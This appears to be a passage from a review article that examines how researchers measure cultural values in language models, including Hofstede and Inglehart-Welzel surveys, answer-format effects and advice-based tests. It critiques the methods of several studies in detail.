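When several countries share a language, a shift caused by the language itself has no single national average to move toward. *We have come a long way and we have a long way* (Glas and Kostenko, 2024) compares surveys from sixteen Arab countries, and each country has its own averages. Suppose that people in one Arabic-speaking country rate something at 2 on average and people in another at 6. A model that has learned the average of all Arabic text might answer 4, 2 points from both. The people who write most of the text online are also not a representative sample of either country.

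An experiment that pairs Arabic with Egypt tests whether Arabic brings a model closer to Egyptians. If it doesn't, the language might have no effect, or it might move the model towards Saudis or Moroccans. The same problem arises with Spanish, which is spoken in both Spain and Mexico. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) avoids relying on one pairing by asking models about each of four societies in each of four languages. Prompts in languages other than English sometimes made the models draw sharper distinctions between societies, but these distinctions were not consistently more accurate.

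English is the hardest case because most studies use it as the neutral starting point. It is an everyday language in Nigeria, India and Singapore as well as in the United States, so a model that assumes anyone writing in English is American will misjudge many of its users. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) points out that researchers cannot separate the effect of the local language from that of English in Nigeria, because the local language is English.

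## Changing the questionnaire and the answer format

If the Western lean is a general property of language models, those that resemble Finns or Australians on the ten questions behind the Inglehart-Welzel map should also resemble them on questions about work or personal goals. Agreement between two measures of the same thing is called convergent validity.

There is good reason to expect such agreement among countries. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) cites Inglehart's finding that the map's two axes account for 71% of the variation between societies. In Tao and colleagues' data, they account for 39% of the variation between individual respondents. The figure for societies is higher because averaging over many people cancels out most individual differences. Anyone who knows that a country's people are secular and tolerant can therefore guess a good deal about their other values.

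Such a guess is riskier for a language model, because its developers may have adjusted its answers on some topics and not others. Khan and colleagues cite a case in which two early OpenAI models that were typically liberal gave notably conservative answers on religion. The instruments also lack a common scale. Didenko and colleagues, who reviewed fourteen of them, point out that nobody can convert a score on Schwartz's self-direction into a position between religious and secular values. Researchers can compare only the conclusions, such as which populations a model resembles most.

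### How Hofstede's questionnaire produces a score

The 2013 manual of Hofstede's Values Survey Module (VSM) gives a formula for each of the six dimensions. The one for individualism is

individualism = 35 × (m₄ − m₁) + 35 × (m₉ − m₆) + C

C is a constant, and each m is a group's average answer to the question with that number, on a scale from 1 (of utmost importance) to 5 (of very little or no importance). The questions ask how important it would be, in choosing an ideal job, to have time for one's personal life (question 1), job security (question 4), interesting work (question 6) and a job that family and friends respect (question 9).

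If a group averages 2 on the first three questions and 3 on the last, its score is 35 × (2 − 2) + 35 × (3 − 2) + C, or 35 + C. If the average for job security then rises from 2 ("very important") to 3 ("of moderate importance"), the score rises by 35 points, to 70 + C. The weights in the six formulas lie between 25 and 40, so a one-point change on one question moves a score by 25 to 40 points.

A national sample's average rarely moves by a whole point, because a large share of people would have to change their answers. A language model that gives the same answer every time it is asked a question can move its average that far by changing that one answer. The formula also allows individualism scores to span 560 points, although countries' published scores mostly lie between 0 and 100.

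Nobody has published the constants behind the countries' scores, so each research team has to choose its own before comparing a model's score with a country's. Asseri and Asseri report that the manual rules out comparing new scores with the published ones.

Even the right constant would not solve the problem, because the published country scores come from older versions of the questionnaire. In Gerlach and Eriksson's survey, country scores from three of the 2013 scales correlated only weakly with the old ones. *Perceptions of the appropriate response to norm violation in 57 societies* left the same three scales out of its analysis because they were so unreliable. The published scores also change. According to The Culture Factor's *Frequently asked questions*, the American score on individualism dropped significantly after a study of 56 countries proposed revising the dimension.

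### Eight models on Hofstede's dimensions

Luther and Brown, whose comparison of English and Chinese appeared above, also ran a wider test in English. In *The American Ghost in the Machine* (Luther and Brown, 2025), they gave the VSM to GPT-4, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4, Llama 3.1, Mistral Large and two versions of DeepSeek. Each model completed the questionnaire 50 times as "an average person" and 50 times as an average person from each of six countries, which made 56 simulated populations. Distance is again the sum of the differences on the six dimensions.

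The first column of figures below gives the total distance for all eight models when the prompt named no country. The second gives the same totals recalculated from the published scores with one constant changed.

| Country | Total distance of the eight models | Total if the constant for uncertainty avoidance were 30 points higher |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,028 | 1,136 |
| Iran | 1,129 | 1,159 |
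| India | 1,276 | 1,425 |
| France | 1,310 | 1,114 |
| Japan | 1,675 | 1,435 |
| China | 1,677 | 1,885 |

The United States comes first, as the Western lean would predict, but Iran comes second and France only fourth. France is much nearer than Iran to where language models usually fall on the Inglehart-Welzel map.

Seven of the eight models were nearer to Iran than to France, and the eighth, DeepSeek-V3.1, was almost equally far from both, so a few unusual models cannot explain the overall result. The nearest country was the United States for five models, Iran for Llama 3.1 and GPT-4, and Japan for Mistral Large, though Mistral Large was still 179 points from Japan.

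The questionnaire explains the order better. In the country scores that reproduce these distances, the United States is about 140 points from Iran and 165 from France. France is farther mainly because the French score about 40 points higher than Americans on both uncertainty avoidance and long-term orientation. A model that answered exactly like Americans would therefore also be nearer to Iran than to France. The order would look odd on Inglehart and Welzel's dimensions, which arrange countries differently from Hofstede's.

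However, even this order is sensitive to how the answers were scored. Luther and Brown chose the constant for each dimension so that the midpoint between the highest and lowest of their 56 populations was 50, so the two most extreme results affect every score on that dimension. The highest score for long-term orientation, 108.5, came from GPT-4.1 answering as an Iranian, and the next highest was 80.5. Without that one population, all the other scores on the dimension would have been 14 points higher. If the constant for uncertainty avoidance were 30 points higher, France would replace the United States as the country nearest to the models.

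Some of the scores consist of little but the centring constant. Mistral Large's default score for individualism was 6.95, which is exactly the constant, because its answers to the four questions cancelled out. The score therefore doesn't show that the model is extremely collectivist, even though the United States scored 91 in the older country data. Llama 3.1 scored 41.95, exactly 35 points more, which is what a one-point difference on one question produces.

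Differences between two scores from the same model do not depend on the constants, so they are better evidence. When the prompt changed the respondent from American to Chinese, the models' individualism scores fell by 42 points on average, which is the right direction but less than the 71-point difference between the two countries. When the respondent changed from American to French, uncertainty avoidance rose by only 4 points, compared with a 40-point difference between the countries. This small change makes it easier to believe Luther and Brown's finding that every model, when told to answer as a French person, scored nearer to the United States than to France.

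The researchers also changed the questions. The questionnaire from Geert Hofstede BV asks how important something would be "to you", but in several prompts they asked how important it is in "the average person's private life". A model may answer differently when it describes people in general, as the results for Portuguese suggested.

### The same model on different batteries

GPT-4 is the clearest example of a model whose cultural position changes with the questionnaire. On the Inglehart-Welzel map it was closest to Australia. On the VSM in English, Luther and Brown twice found it much closer to China than to the United States. Masoud and colleagues (2025), cited by Asseri and Asseri, also found that its VSM answers matched Chinese values better than American or Arab ones. All these results compare a model's scores with published country scores, so the scoring may explain part of the difference.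 Even so, a model's place on the map is not enough to infer its place on Hofstede's dimensions.

Comparisons between prompts hold up better when the questionnaire changes. In Rigouts Terryn and Bulté's eleven-language experiment, the same prompts helped on both the World Values Survey and the VSM, but this doesn't establish that the two questionnaires give the same picture of a model's cultural values.

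The apparent effect of language may also depend on the questionnaire. Didenko and colleagues first tested six models in five languages, using short scenarios based on Hofstede's dimensions. One model's answers often varied more between languages than different models' answers did within one language. When they later used scenarios based on the Inglehart-Welzel axes, asking in Russian changed the scores only slightly. The two studies also used different models, so the cause of the difference is uncertain.

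Results vary by topic even within one questionnaire. In the newer scenarios, the models chose the more secular or emancipative option 76% of the time when the subject was family and 58% when it was work. A questionnaire about family life would therefore make the same models look considerably more liberal than one about the workplace. Averages can also hide opposite answers. In the earlier study, the Russian models YandexGPT and GigaChat chose clearly individualist answers in some scenarios and clearly collectivist ones in others, so their average was moderate even though they seldom gave moderate answers.

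Khan and colleagues tested whether a few of Hofstede's dimensions predict the rest. They divided 65 countries among five models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large) and had each model answer the VSM as people from its 13 countries. A clustering algorithm grouped countries with similar scores on all six dimensions. The researchers repeated the grouping with every smaller set of dimensions and measured how well the groupings agreed, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match.

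Agreement was close to chance with only one or a few dimensions. It rose above 0.8 with most of the dimensions, partly because a grouping based on five dimensions uses most of the same data as one based on all six. The published scores of real countries behaved much like the models' answers, so similarity on one dimension is a poor guide to the others among human populations too. If a model resembles Americans on individualism but not on masculinity, that is therefore no sign of a defect peculiar to language models. However, each country's answers came from a single model, so some of the differences between countries may be differences between models.

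Studies using other questionnaires have not settled the question. In *LLM-GLOBE*, Karinshak, Hu and colleagues (2024) compared four American and four Chinese models on the nine dimensions of GLOBE, a study of leadership and culture in 62 societies, and concluded that open-ended tasks were more promising than fixed questions. Schwartz's questionnaires have a better record among people than the VSM. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* reports that earlier studies found stronger evidence that his short descriptions of people measure the same values in different European countries. In *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* (2026), Branco, Silva and colleagues object to all such surveys, arguing that survey statistics miss what a group regards as its own culture, such as fado music in Portugal.

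Comparing results across questionnaires has been difficult because there is little data from people who have answered more than one. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) helps by providing a data set in which the same participants answer 21 of Schwartz's questions and 24 of Hofstede's, first for themselves and then for most people in their culture. Researchers can use it to measure how closely the two questionnaires agree among humans. Without that baseline, it is hard to tell whether a difference between a model's results on the two is unusual.

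### Reversing the answer options

The answer format can change a result even when the questions stay the same. Khan and colleagues asked their five models 180 opinion questions, each with four answer options. Sometimes 1 meant "very important" and 4 "not at all important", and sometimes the scale was reversed. In a separate comparison, the model had to reply with a number alone or with the words of the option. They set the temperature to zero and ran each prompt three times.

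Every model's answers changed significantly. The average shift was often larger than the spread between the 15 countries in the data (0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1). One step on a four-point scale is 0.33, so a shift of this size only requires a third of the answers to move one step in the same direction.

A shift of 0.114 can easily hide the difference between two typical countries. It is less likely to hide the contrast between Finland and Jordan on the Inglehart-Welzel map, because Inglehart and Welzel chose questions on which countries differ more than usual. The experiment is therefore better evidence against precise rankings of countries than against a broad cultural lean.

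Researchers can also read an answer off a model in several ways, and Shen, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies*, compared three of them on 206 questions from the World Values Survey:

- the probability that the model assigns to the label of each option, such as "A"
- the probability of the whole answer, such as "A. Strongly agree"
- the answers that the model actually writes, over ten samples

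The models were open-weight, with up to 72 billion parameters, and all prompts were in English. With every method, reversing the options or changing their labels altered many answers, even after averaging over three styles of prompt. Larger models were more stable, and the probability of the whole answer was the most stable measure. Some models treat "A" with a space before it as a different symbol from "A" without one, and choosing the wrong symbol could change more than half the answers.

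Shen and colleagues point out that a method could be perfectly stable and still tell us nothing, for example if it gave every option the same probability. They therefore checked whether each method responded to information about a country and whether it predicted other judgements. Naming a country brought the answers closer to that country's survey results for nearly every model and method, though the written answers of several models hardly changed. The methods predicted other judgements only weakly. For example, a model that calls family very important might be expected to approve of someone taking in elderly parents, but the correlations between values and ratings of such actions were mostly between 0.1 and 0.3.

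Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026), in *STONIC*, compared models' ratings with their choices. They presented 5,144 situations to 35 versions of open-weight models. Each model first rated each possible response separately, then chose between pairs of responses, with each pair shown in both orders. Only 17 versions gave enough usable answers for this comparison. The typical version chose the response it had rated higher about 73% of the time (counting ties as half), compared with 50% expected by chance.

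The order of the options affected choices in all 18 model versions that met the researchers' criteria for this test. Ten preferred the first option and eight the second, so an average over models would hide most of the effect. Conformity and benevolence ranked highest among Schwartz's values in the ratings, but self-direction and conformity ranked highest in the choices. Self-direction is the value most closely tied to the autonomy that Western respondents emphasise, so these models could appear more Western in a study based on choices than in one based on ratings. The ranking of values from a standard Schwartz questionnaire was almost unrelated to the ranking from the models' free-text answers (correlation of 0.04).

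Presenting the answer options in a fixed order can bias a benchmark. In Didenko and colleagues' scenarios, the secular or emancipative option came second in 129 of the 141 cases where an automatic check could identify it, and the order never changed in the main test. A model that tended to choose the second option regardless of its content would therefore look secular and emancipative. A pilot study found no substantial effect of order, but its size and the models it used are not reported. The researchers plan to repeat the test with both orders.

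### Choosing between cover letters

To avoid direct questions about values, Khan and colleagues also had the five models judge job applications. GPT-4o rewrote cover letters from the technology sector to make 100 pairs for each of the six Hofstede dimensions. The letters in each pair expressed opposite ends of the dimension, so one might stress personal achievement and the other teamwork. If a model consistently preferred the individualist letters, that would reveal a cultural preference.

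The researchers then changed the task in four ways. The models rated the letters either together or separately, on scales with four, five or six points, with or without giving reasons first, and as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach. Asking for reasons made the largest difference, with effect sizes of 0.77 for long-term orientation and 0.49 for indulgence. The role had significant effects of about 0.3 to 0.4 on long-term orientation, uncertainty avoidance and individualism. The number of points on the scale had effects below 0.1 throughout, and none of these changes had much effect on the results for power distance.

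Some of these changes could reasonably affect the ratings. A career coach may judge a letter differently from a hiring manager, and asking a model for reasons may bring out details that a quick rating misses. The effects of the rating scale are small but harder to justify, because adding a point to the scale should not make the same letter more attractive. The experiment also depends on GPT-4o's version of a collectivist or indulgent letter, which no human readers appear to have checked.

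### When the model may decline to choose

The sharpest dispute about answer formats concerns how language models value human lives. Mazeika and colleagues asked GPT-4o to make many choices between outcomes, such as saving ten people in the United States or ten in Nigeria. They inferred from its answers that the model valued American lives well below Chinese ones, and Chinese lives below Pakistani ones. They considered this bias deeply ingrained.

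Khan and colleagues suspected that the lack of a neutral option had produced the result. They had GPT-4o compare 11 countries in every possible pair, in both orders, three times each. With four answers, each favouring one side, GPT-4o again ranked some countries above others. When they added a fifth answer, "No preference", it chose that answer in every comparison, so all 11 countries had the same score.

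This shows that the forced answers do not reveal how GPT-4o would respond if it were free to treat lives as equal. Still, something about the countries must have affected the forced answers. Random picks would have given all countries about the same score, and a habit of choosing the first option would largely have cancelled out because each pair appeared in both orders. A forced choice cannot show how strong the influence is, since a slight tendency and a strong one can lead to the same answer.

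The neutral answer is also ambiguous, since it may reflect equal regard for all lives or be a safe reply the model learned during fine-tuning. People also tend to avoid such comparisons when they can. The two teams analysed their data differently as well. Mazeika and colleagues estimated how many lives in one country the model would trade for one in another, while Khan and colleagues averaged ratings. Their results are compatible if GPT-4o has weak tendencies that affect its answers only when it has to take a side.

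Researchers disagree about how forced choice affects measured values in general. Didenko and colleagues cite one study in which models' choices looked almost random after corrections for the order and labels of the options, and another in which cultural differences became stronger when the models could answer freely. A third study found that multiple-choice and open answers were fairly consistent.

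Questionnaires may disagree partly because only some questions offer a middle answer. One of the ten questions behind the Inglehart-Welzel map asks whether most people can be trusted or whether one needs to be very careful, so a model has to choose one. Every VSM question offers a middle answer. If a model chose it each time, every difference in the formulas would be zero, and its six scores would equal the researchers' six constants.

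### Country prompts on the 180 questions

Khan and colleagues also told their models to answer the 180 opinion questions as people from each of the 15 countries. With a prompt adapted from earlier work, the average distance between the models' answers and people's answers was 6.14 times the average distance between the answers of people from different countries. An automatically optimised prompt, which included examples of real answers, reduced the ratio to 1.94.

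By this measure, the people of one country are a better guide to another country's opinions than any of the models. But the comparison puts the models at a disadvantage. If half of a country's people choose the first of four options and half choose the last, the average falls between the second and third options. Neither a model that gives one answer per question nor a single citizen of that country could match that average.

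The test shows that the models were poor at imitating named countries, but not which countries their default answers resemble when the prompt names none. The five models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the test is weak evidence about how well current models follow instructions to imitate a country. The researchers stress that their experiments were limited and that survey-based tests may still work in particular circumstances.

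### Questions worded in opposite directions

A model may also prefer one end of the scale whatever the question says. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, measured this tendency with pairs of questions worded in opposite directions. On a five-point scale, an anxious person should agree with "I worry about things" and disagree with "I keep my cool". If f is the average answer to questions of the first kind and r the average answer to the reversed ones, then

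trait = 3 + (f − r) / 2

response bias = (f + r) / 2 − 3

Someone who answers 4 and 2 has a trait score of 4 and no bias. Someone who answers 4 and 4 has a neutral trait score of 3 and a bias of 1. A questionnaire with no reversed questions would give both people the same score for anxiety.

Meyer and colleagues gave 29 personality and risk instruments to 56 models. For the five main personality traits, response bias accounted for 81% to 90% of the variation between models, compared with 9% to 16% of the variation among almost 21,000 people. Instruments with few or no reversed questions seemed highly reliable, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.85 to 0.96, but apparent reliability fell to about zero on balanced instruments. Average bias was 0.48 for open-weight models, 0.23 for the newest commercial models, including GPT-5.4, and 0.09 for humans.

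These percentages describe differences between models, so they would not show a lean that all models share. The study also did not cover cultural values. A preference for high numbers could not produce the whole lean towards self-expression on the Inglehart-Welzel map. It would make a model rate homosexuality as more justifiable, but also report less happiness, less trust and less willingness to sign a petition, because the survey codes those responses with higher numbers. Hofstede's formulas also offer some protection against such a preference, because subtracting one answer from another removes any tendency that raises both equally.

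The problem persists in newer models. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), which includes GPT-6 Luna Decisions, found that every model distinguished normal from reversed statements less sharply than people did. For several models, nearly all of the shift came from too much agreement with the reversed statements, which suggests that the models misread reversed wording rather than agreeing with statements in general. Meyer and colleagues found little change when they left out reversed questions containing a negation, so difficulty with words such as "not" cannot be the whole explanation.

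## From survey answers to advice and debate

Almost all the results so far come from ratings or from choices between fixed options. Someone who asks a model whether to leave an unhappy marriage gets several paragraphs of advice, and a cultural bias that appears in ratings may not appear in that advice. Libovický points out that most survey-based tests ask for a single option or number, which limits how far their results apply to longer text.

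Some researchers distrust questionnaires because a model may recognise the questions as a test of cultural values and give answers that don't match its advice, much as people give interviewers socially acceptable answers. A model may also avoid taking a position. Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026), in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, put survey questions directly to three small models. Llama declined 10% of them when it had to answer as a person from a named country, and 30% when the prompt also described that person's values. Qwen gave 5 or 6, the middle of a ten-point scale, in 40% of its answers.

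Free-text replies have to be turned into numbers. Having people read hundreds of them in many languages is expensive, so researchers usually use another language model, called a judge, which may misclassify the advice or have the same bias as the model it is scoring. Some replies also take no position that can be scored. In a spot check cited by Didenko and colleagues, five out of six free-text replies from GPT-4 to dilemmas about values were balanced.

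### Advice for users from ten countries

The most direct test of whether the lean appears in advice is *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, by the independent researcher Pruthvinath Jeripity Venkata. He wrote ten dilemmas, each ending with "What should I do?" In one, a husband expects his wife to give up her career. In another, an eldest child has a job offer abroad, but the parents are ageing and need support. He put the dilemmas to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash at temperature zero, under four conditions:

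- in English, with no country cue
- in the local language, with no country cue
- in the local language, with a sentence such as "I am from India"
- in English, with the same sentence

Comparing the last two conditions shows the effect of language when the stated country stays the same. The English prompt without a cue is identical for every country, so Jeripity Venkata ran it once and treated it as the American baseline. The other three conditions covered nine countries, bringing the total to 840 replies. The abstract mentions seven languages, but the results cover nine, including English. No model refused to answer, whereas refusals left gaps in survey data.

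Two judges, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3, rated each reply from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist), with 3 as balanced. Jeripity Venkata averaged the two ratings and subtracted the country's average answer to a related World Values Survey question, rescaled to the same 1-to-5 range. A positive gap is meant to show that the advice is more individualist than the country's people.

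The average gap was +0.76 overall, +0.92 for GPT-5.4, +0.89 for Claude and +0.46 for Gemini. Nigeria had the largest gap (+1.85), and Japan was the only country with a negative one (−0.43). The table shows the average scores of the advice for each country. The last two columns are recalculated from the published figures and rounded.

| Country | Local language, no cue | Local language with cue | English with cue | Average benchmark | Average gap |
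|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria (English) | 4.17 | 3.77 | 3.78 | 2.1 | +1.9 |
| India | 3.15 | 2.93 | 3.05 | 2.2 | +0.8 |
| China | 3.95 | 3.50 | 3.50 | 2.5 | +1.2 |
| Russia | 4.02 | 4.00 | 3.85 | 2.8 | +1.2 |
| Brazil | 4.10 | 4.27 | 4.02 | 3.2 | +0.9 |
| South Korea | 3.98 | 3.87 | 3.77 | 3.3 | +0.5 |
| Germany | 4.10 | 4.15 | 4.40 | 3.5 | +0.7 |
| Mexico | 4.05 | 3.52 | 3.50 | 3.5 | +0.2 |
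| United States (English) | 4.23 | none | none | 3.6 | +0.6 |
| Japan | 3.90 | 3.63 | 3.50 | 4.1 | −0.4 |

Jeripity Venkata names Nigeria and India as the countries with the largest gaps, but in his own figures China and Russia both have larger gaps than India.

Naming the country generally changed the advice more than using its language did. When the user named no country, seven of the eight languages other than English scored between 3.90 and 4.10, not far below the English baseline of 4.23, while Hindi scored 3.15. The advice was just as collectivist in English when the user mentioned being from India, so even if formal Hindi sounds more deferential than everyday English, that can't fully explain the low Hindi score.

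When the prompt named the user's country, switching from English to the local language made Claude's advice 0.14 points less individualist and Gemini's 0.14 points more individualist. GPT-5.4's advice became 0.09 points more individualist, which was not statistically significant. The evidence that the models shift in opposite directions is weak. The p-values for Claude and Gemini were 0.017 and 0.034, and the usual correction for running three tests would raise them to 0.051 and 0.10. GPT-5.4's shift is also close to Gemini's, so there is little basis for saying that language affects one model and not the other. All three shifts are small compared with the 1.35-point gap between English advice for a user from Germany and for one from India.

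The judges were told each user's country and might have applied a different standard to each. Nigeria provides a check on this because its local language was English, so its prompts without a cue were the same as the American ones. The replies scored 4.17 when the judges were told the user was Nigerian and 4.23 when they were told the user was American. For Nigeria at least, this information made little difference to the scores.

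### What the benchmark measures

The gap depends as much on the benchmark as on the advice, and the benchmark has serious faults. Jeripity Venkata identifies each survey question by number and topic, but in the World Values Survey questionnaire, four of the five numbers belong to questions on other topics.

| Dilemmas | Topic given in the study | Question with that number |
|---|---|---|
| Career against parents' wishes, challenging a manager, questioning a doctor | Authority | Confidence in the government |
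| Woman's career after marriage | Gender roles | Confidence in universities |
| Arranged marriage, unhappy marriage | Divorce | Whether greater respect for authority would be good |
| Eldest child's job abroad, reporting a relative | Obedience | Whether men make better business executives |
| Seeing a therapist, religious event against career | Religion | Importance of religion |

The numbers could be misprints, with the right data behind them, but the benchmarks suggest otherwise. If they measured acceptance of divorce, Americans (2.10) would be less accepting than Indians (2.39), with Nigeria at the bottom of the scale and Japan at the top. These positions make more sense for respect for authority. In IHSN's catalogue entry for Nigeria, *World Values Survey* (2024), 90.6% of respondents thought greater respect for authority would be a good thing. In its entry for Japan, *World Values Survey*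 (2023), 80.6% thought it would be a bad thing. Jeripity Venkata had GPT-4o match the dilemmas to the same five survey variables, and its matches were largely the same as his. This check could easily miss the error if GPT-4o relied on the topic labels.

The reported gap of 1.85 points on women's careers therefore appears to compare the models' advice with people's confidence in universities. Even using the right questions would not completely solve the problem, because the importance of religion and the individualism of a piece of advice are different quantities. There is no evidence that people who score 2 on the first would give advice that scores 2 on the second.

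The rescaling also seems to exaggerate differences between countries. The paper's formula converts the two ends of the answer scale to 1 and 5. For respect for authority, that formula gives Japan about 4.6 and Nigeria 1.2, but the published benchmarks are 5.00 and 1.00. Jeripity Venkata probably stretched the values so that the lowest and highest countries became 1 and 5. For these answers, the stretching widens Nigeria's gap and narrows Japan's, which are the two most striking results in the study.

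The judges' scores don't depend on the benchmark, so they are better evidence. They average 3.8 across all 840 replies, on the individualist side of the scale. Adding the benchmarks back to the reported gaps gives an average of about 4.3 for the woman's career and 4.2 for the arranged marriage, but only 3.1 for challenging a manager. The models were much more individualist about marriage than about work.

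However, the dilemmas invite individualist advice, because the users often say what they want. The woman whose husband expects her to stay at home writes, "I do not want to give up my career." A Nigerian aunt might well tell her to keep her job, so a researcher would have to know what Nigerians would advise the same woman before showing that the models' advice is too individualist for Nigeria.

The significance test also overstates how certain the result is. It treats the 840 replies as independent, but the 84 replies to each dilemma tend to have similar gaps (a correlation of 0.27). A standard correction, which Didenko and colleagues describe, multiplies the variance of the average by 1 + 0.27 × (84 − 1), or 23.4. The replies then carry about as much information as 36 independent ones, and the test statistic falls from 15.65 to about 3.2. The average gap is still distinguishable from zero,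 but the paper is wrong to call the simple test conservative.

### Whether Japan is an exception

Jeripity Venkata concludes that the models have an outdated picture of Japan as hierarchical and group-oriented. Japan's negative gap is poor evidence for this. Its benchmark is 5.00, the highest possible score, on four of the ten dilemmas, so the models' advice on those can only match the benchmark or fall below it. If the benchmark on those four were 4.00, Japan's average gap would shrink from −0.43 to −0.03. When Jeripity Venkata left out the three dilemmas about marriage and women's careers, the gap widened slightly, to −0.48, but that calculation still included the two dilemmas about therapy and religion, which both have a benchmark of 5.00.

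The advice itself doesn't set Japan apart. Its average score was about 3.7, the same as for China and Mexico.

Another benchmark could therefore remove the exception, depending on its questions. World Values Survey's *9 Distinctive Trends in Japan* (2021) reports that people in Japan consider work comparatively unimportant, and that Japan ranks just behind Europe and other developed countries in acceptance of homosexuality. On questions like these, Japan would probably still look fairly individualist. But the same survey also includes a question on whether adult children have a duty to provide long-term care for their parents. That question is much closer to the dilemma about the eldest child, and people who are secular and tolerant can still take that duty seriously.

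Some evidence for a stereotype doesn't depend on the benchmark. When users writing in English said they were from Germany, the models' advice scored 4.40, compared with 3.50 when they said they were from Japan. Yet Germans and Japanese gave similar answers in the eleven-language survey experiment. The difference in advice would be a mistake if they also have similar views on family duty, but the experiment doesn't show whether they do.

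### How reliable the judges are

No human raters scored the replies, and the ratings of Jeripity Venkata's two judges correlated at only 0.575. The average of two such ratings has a reliability of 2 × 0.575 / (1 + 0.575), or 0.73, by a standard formula. This is good enough to compare averages over many replies, because random errors largely cancel out. A bias that both judges share would not cancel out, and Jeripity Venkata worries that it would inflate the scores. It could also lower them, because a judge that treats personal autonomy as the default might rate individualist advice as balanced.

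Two ways of scoring the same text can also give different results. Won and Hu, who compared foreign-language advice with native-speaker role play, took their questions from an online forum. One poster complained about a boyfriend who always answered criticism with "I didn't mean to". In Korean, GPT-5.5 suggested telling him that the feedback was meant to help the relationship. When playing a Korean speaker in English, it suggested demanding that he take responsibility.

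Won and Hu scored the advice by counting words in dictionary categories such as affiliation, and by using GPT-4o as a judge. The English versions contained more words about friendship and support, but GPT-4o rated them as less attentive to feelings and relationships. A researcher who used only the word counts might have concluded that playing a native speaker made the models more considerate.

Researchers can instead let people judge the text. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) recruited 3,000 participants in each of five countries (the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India). Its 60 everyday prompts each came with four short replies that differed in, for example, individualism or position on one of the two Inglehart-Welzel axes. If people in each country choose the reply they prefer, researchers can compare those choices with a model's default reply, without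 having to use survey answers about religion as a benchmark for career advice.

### Debate statements in English and Chinese

Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues (2026) looked for a cultural lean in opinions on public issues rather than in personal advice. For *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements*, they took 281 statements from Kialo, a website for structured debates, and linked each to one or more of Hofstede's dimensions. GPT-4.1, Llama 3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5 argued for and against each statement, in English and in Chinese, and then agreed or disagreed with it. For example, agreeing that organ donation should be mandatory counted as −2 on individualism, and disagreeing as +2.

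Language made little difference to most averages. On individualism, GPT-4.1 scored 0.15 in English and 0.12 in Chinese, and DeepSeek scored 0.19 and 0.13. Most comparisons between the languages were not statistically significant, but some dimensions had too few statements to detect small differences. Long-term orientation had only 24 statements, yet the paper reports DeepSeek's change from 1.09 to 1.00 on that dimension as significant. A single changed answer could produce that change, so the significance tests need checking.

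Negru and colleagues conclude that models reflect the values of the country where their developers work. Their main comparison used only statements on which the American and Chinese models disagreed, so the two groups were bound to differ. The differences went in the same direction as those between American and Chinese people on all six dimensions, which is some evidence for the claim. But each group of models answered in its own country's main language, so the comparison can't separate the effect of origin from that of language.

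The results for all 281 statements are less clear. In English, individualism averaged 0.25 for the two American models and 0.12 for the two Chinese ones, on a scale from −2 to 2. The American models differed from each other much more on uncertainty avoidance (−0.67 for GPT-4.1 and 0.07 for Llama). DeepSeek resembled the American models on power distance and masculinity, which fits its closeness to the United States on Hofstede's questionnaire.

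The same four models had also assigned each statement to a dimension and labeled what agreement with it meant. Four people checked a sample and confirmed the choice of dimension in about 95% of cases. The models' combined label differed from the checkers' by 0.33 to 0.59 points on average for the direction and strength of the scores, while pairs of checkers typically differed by 0.50 to 1.20. The checkers came from the United States and Europe, and no Chinese speaker reviewed the machine translations.

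### Survey questions turned into decisions

Dang and colleagues stayed closer to the original map by turning the ten questions behind it into scenarios in which the model has to choose between two actions. For example, the model decides whether a company should replace religious holidays with days off that employees choose, instead of rating the importance of religion. These are still forced choices in English, but they look less like a survey.

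The researchers recorded the probability that the model assigned to each option and converted it to the scale of the survey question. For example, a model that gives the more permissive option a probability of 0.8 in scenarios about homosexuality gets a rating of 8.2 on the scale from 1 to 10.

When asked the survey questions directly, the three models (Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 4B and Gemma 3 4B) already fell in the secular, self-expressive part of the map. The scenarios moved all of them further in that direction, which suggests that the neutral survey answers understated the lean. But some of the shift may come from converting choice probabilities into ratings. A model that only slightly prefers an option may still choose it with probability 0.95, which becomes a rating of 9.6. That rating looks like strong conviction, but the probability only measures how predictable the choice is.

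The table gives the models' distances from three countries in the scenarios. In the last column, the prompt described a person from India whose views matched the average Indian answers to the ten survey questions.

| Model | Denmark, no cue | Mexico, no cue | India, no cue | India, country named | India, with survey profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 2.14 | 3.90 | 3.66 | 3.59 | 2.55 |
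| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.71 | 2.65 | 2.45 | 2.58 | 2.20 |
| Qwen3 4B | 2.08 | 3.81 | 3.59 | 3.48 | 2.40 |

All three models were closest to Denmark, and naming India in the prompt hardly changed their distance from India. They stayed more than two units from India even when the prompt included typical Indians' answers. Dang and colleagues brought Qwen to within 0.63 units by also changing its internal activity while it read the scenarios, and they tuned the strength of the change to India's position. Qwen could therefore make choices close to India's, but prompting alone did not produce them.

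The researchers gave both the survey and the scenarios to 65 people in Vietnam to check that the two measure the same values. They report a significant relationship between the two sets of answers for six of the ten questions. For instance, people who considered God more important chose the religious option more often (a correlation of 0.65). But the correlation for trust was −0.30, which seems to mean that more trusting people chose the trusting option less often.

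Only one of the five questions that define the self-expression axis, the one about homosexuality, had a clear relationship in the expected direction. The scenarios are therefore better evidence for a secular lean than for a self-expressive one. In Tao and colleagues' original survey, the lean towards self-expression was more stable than the secular lean.

### Stated values and choices

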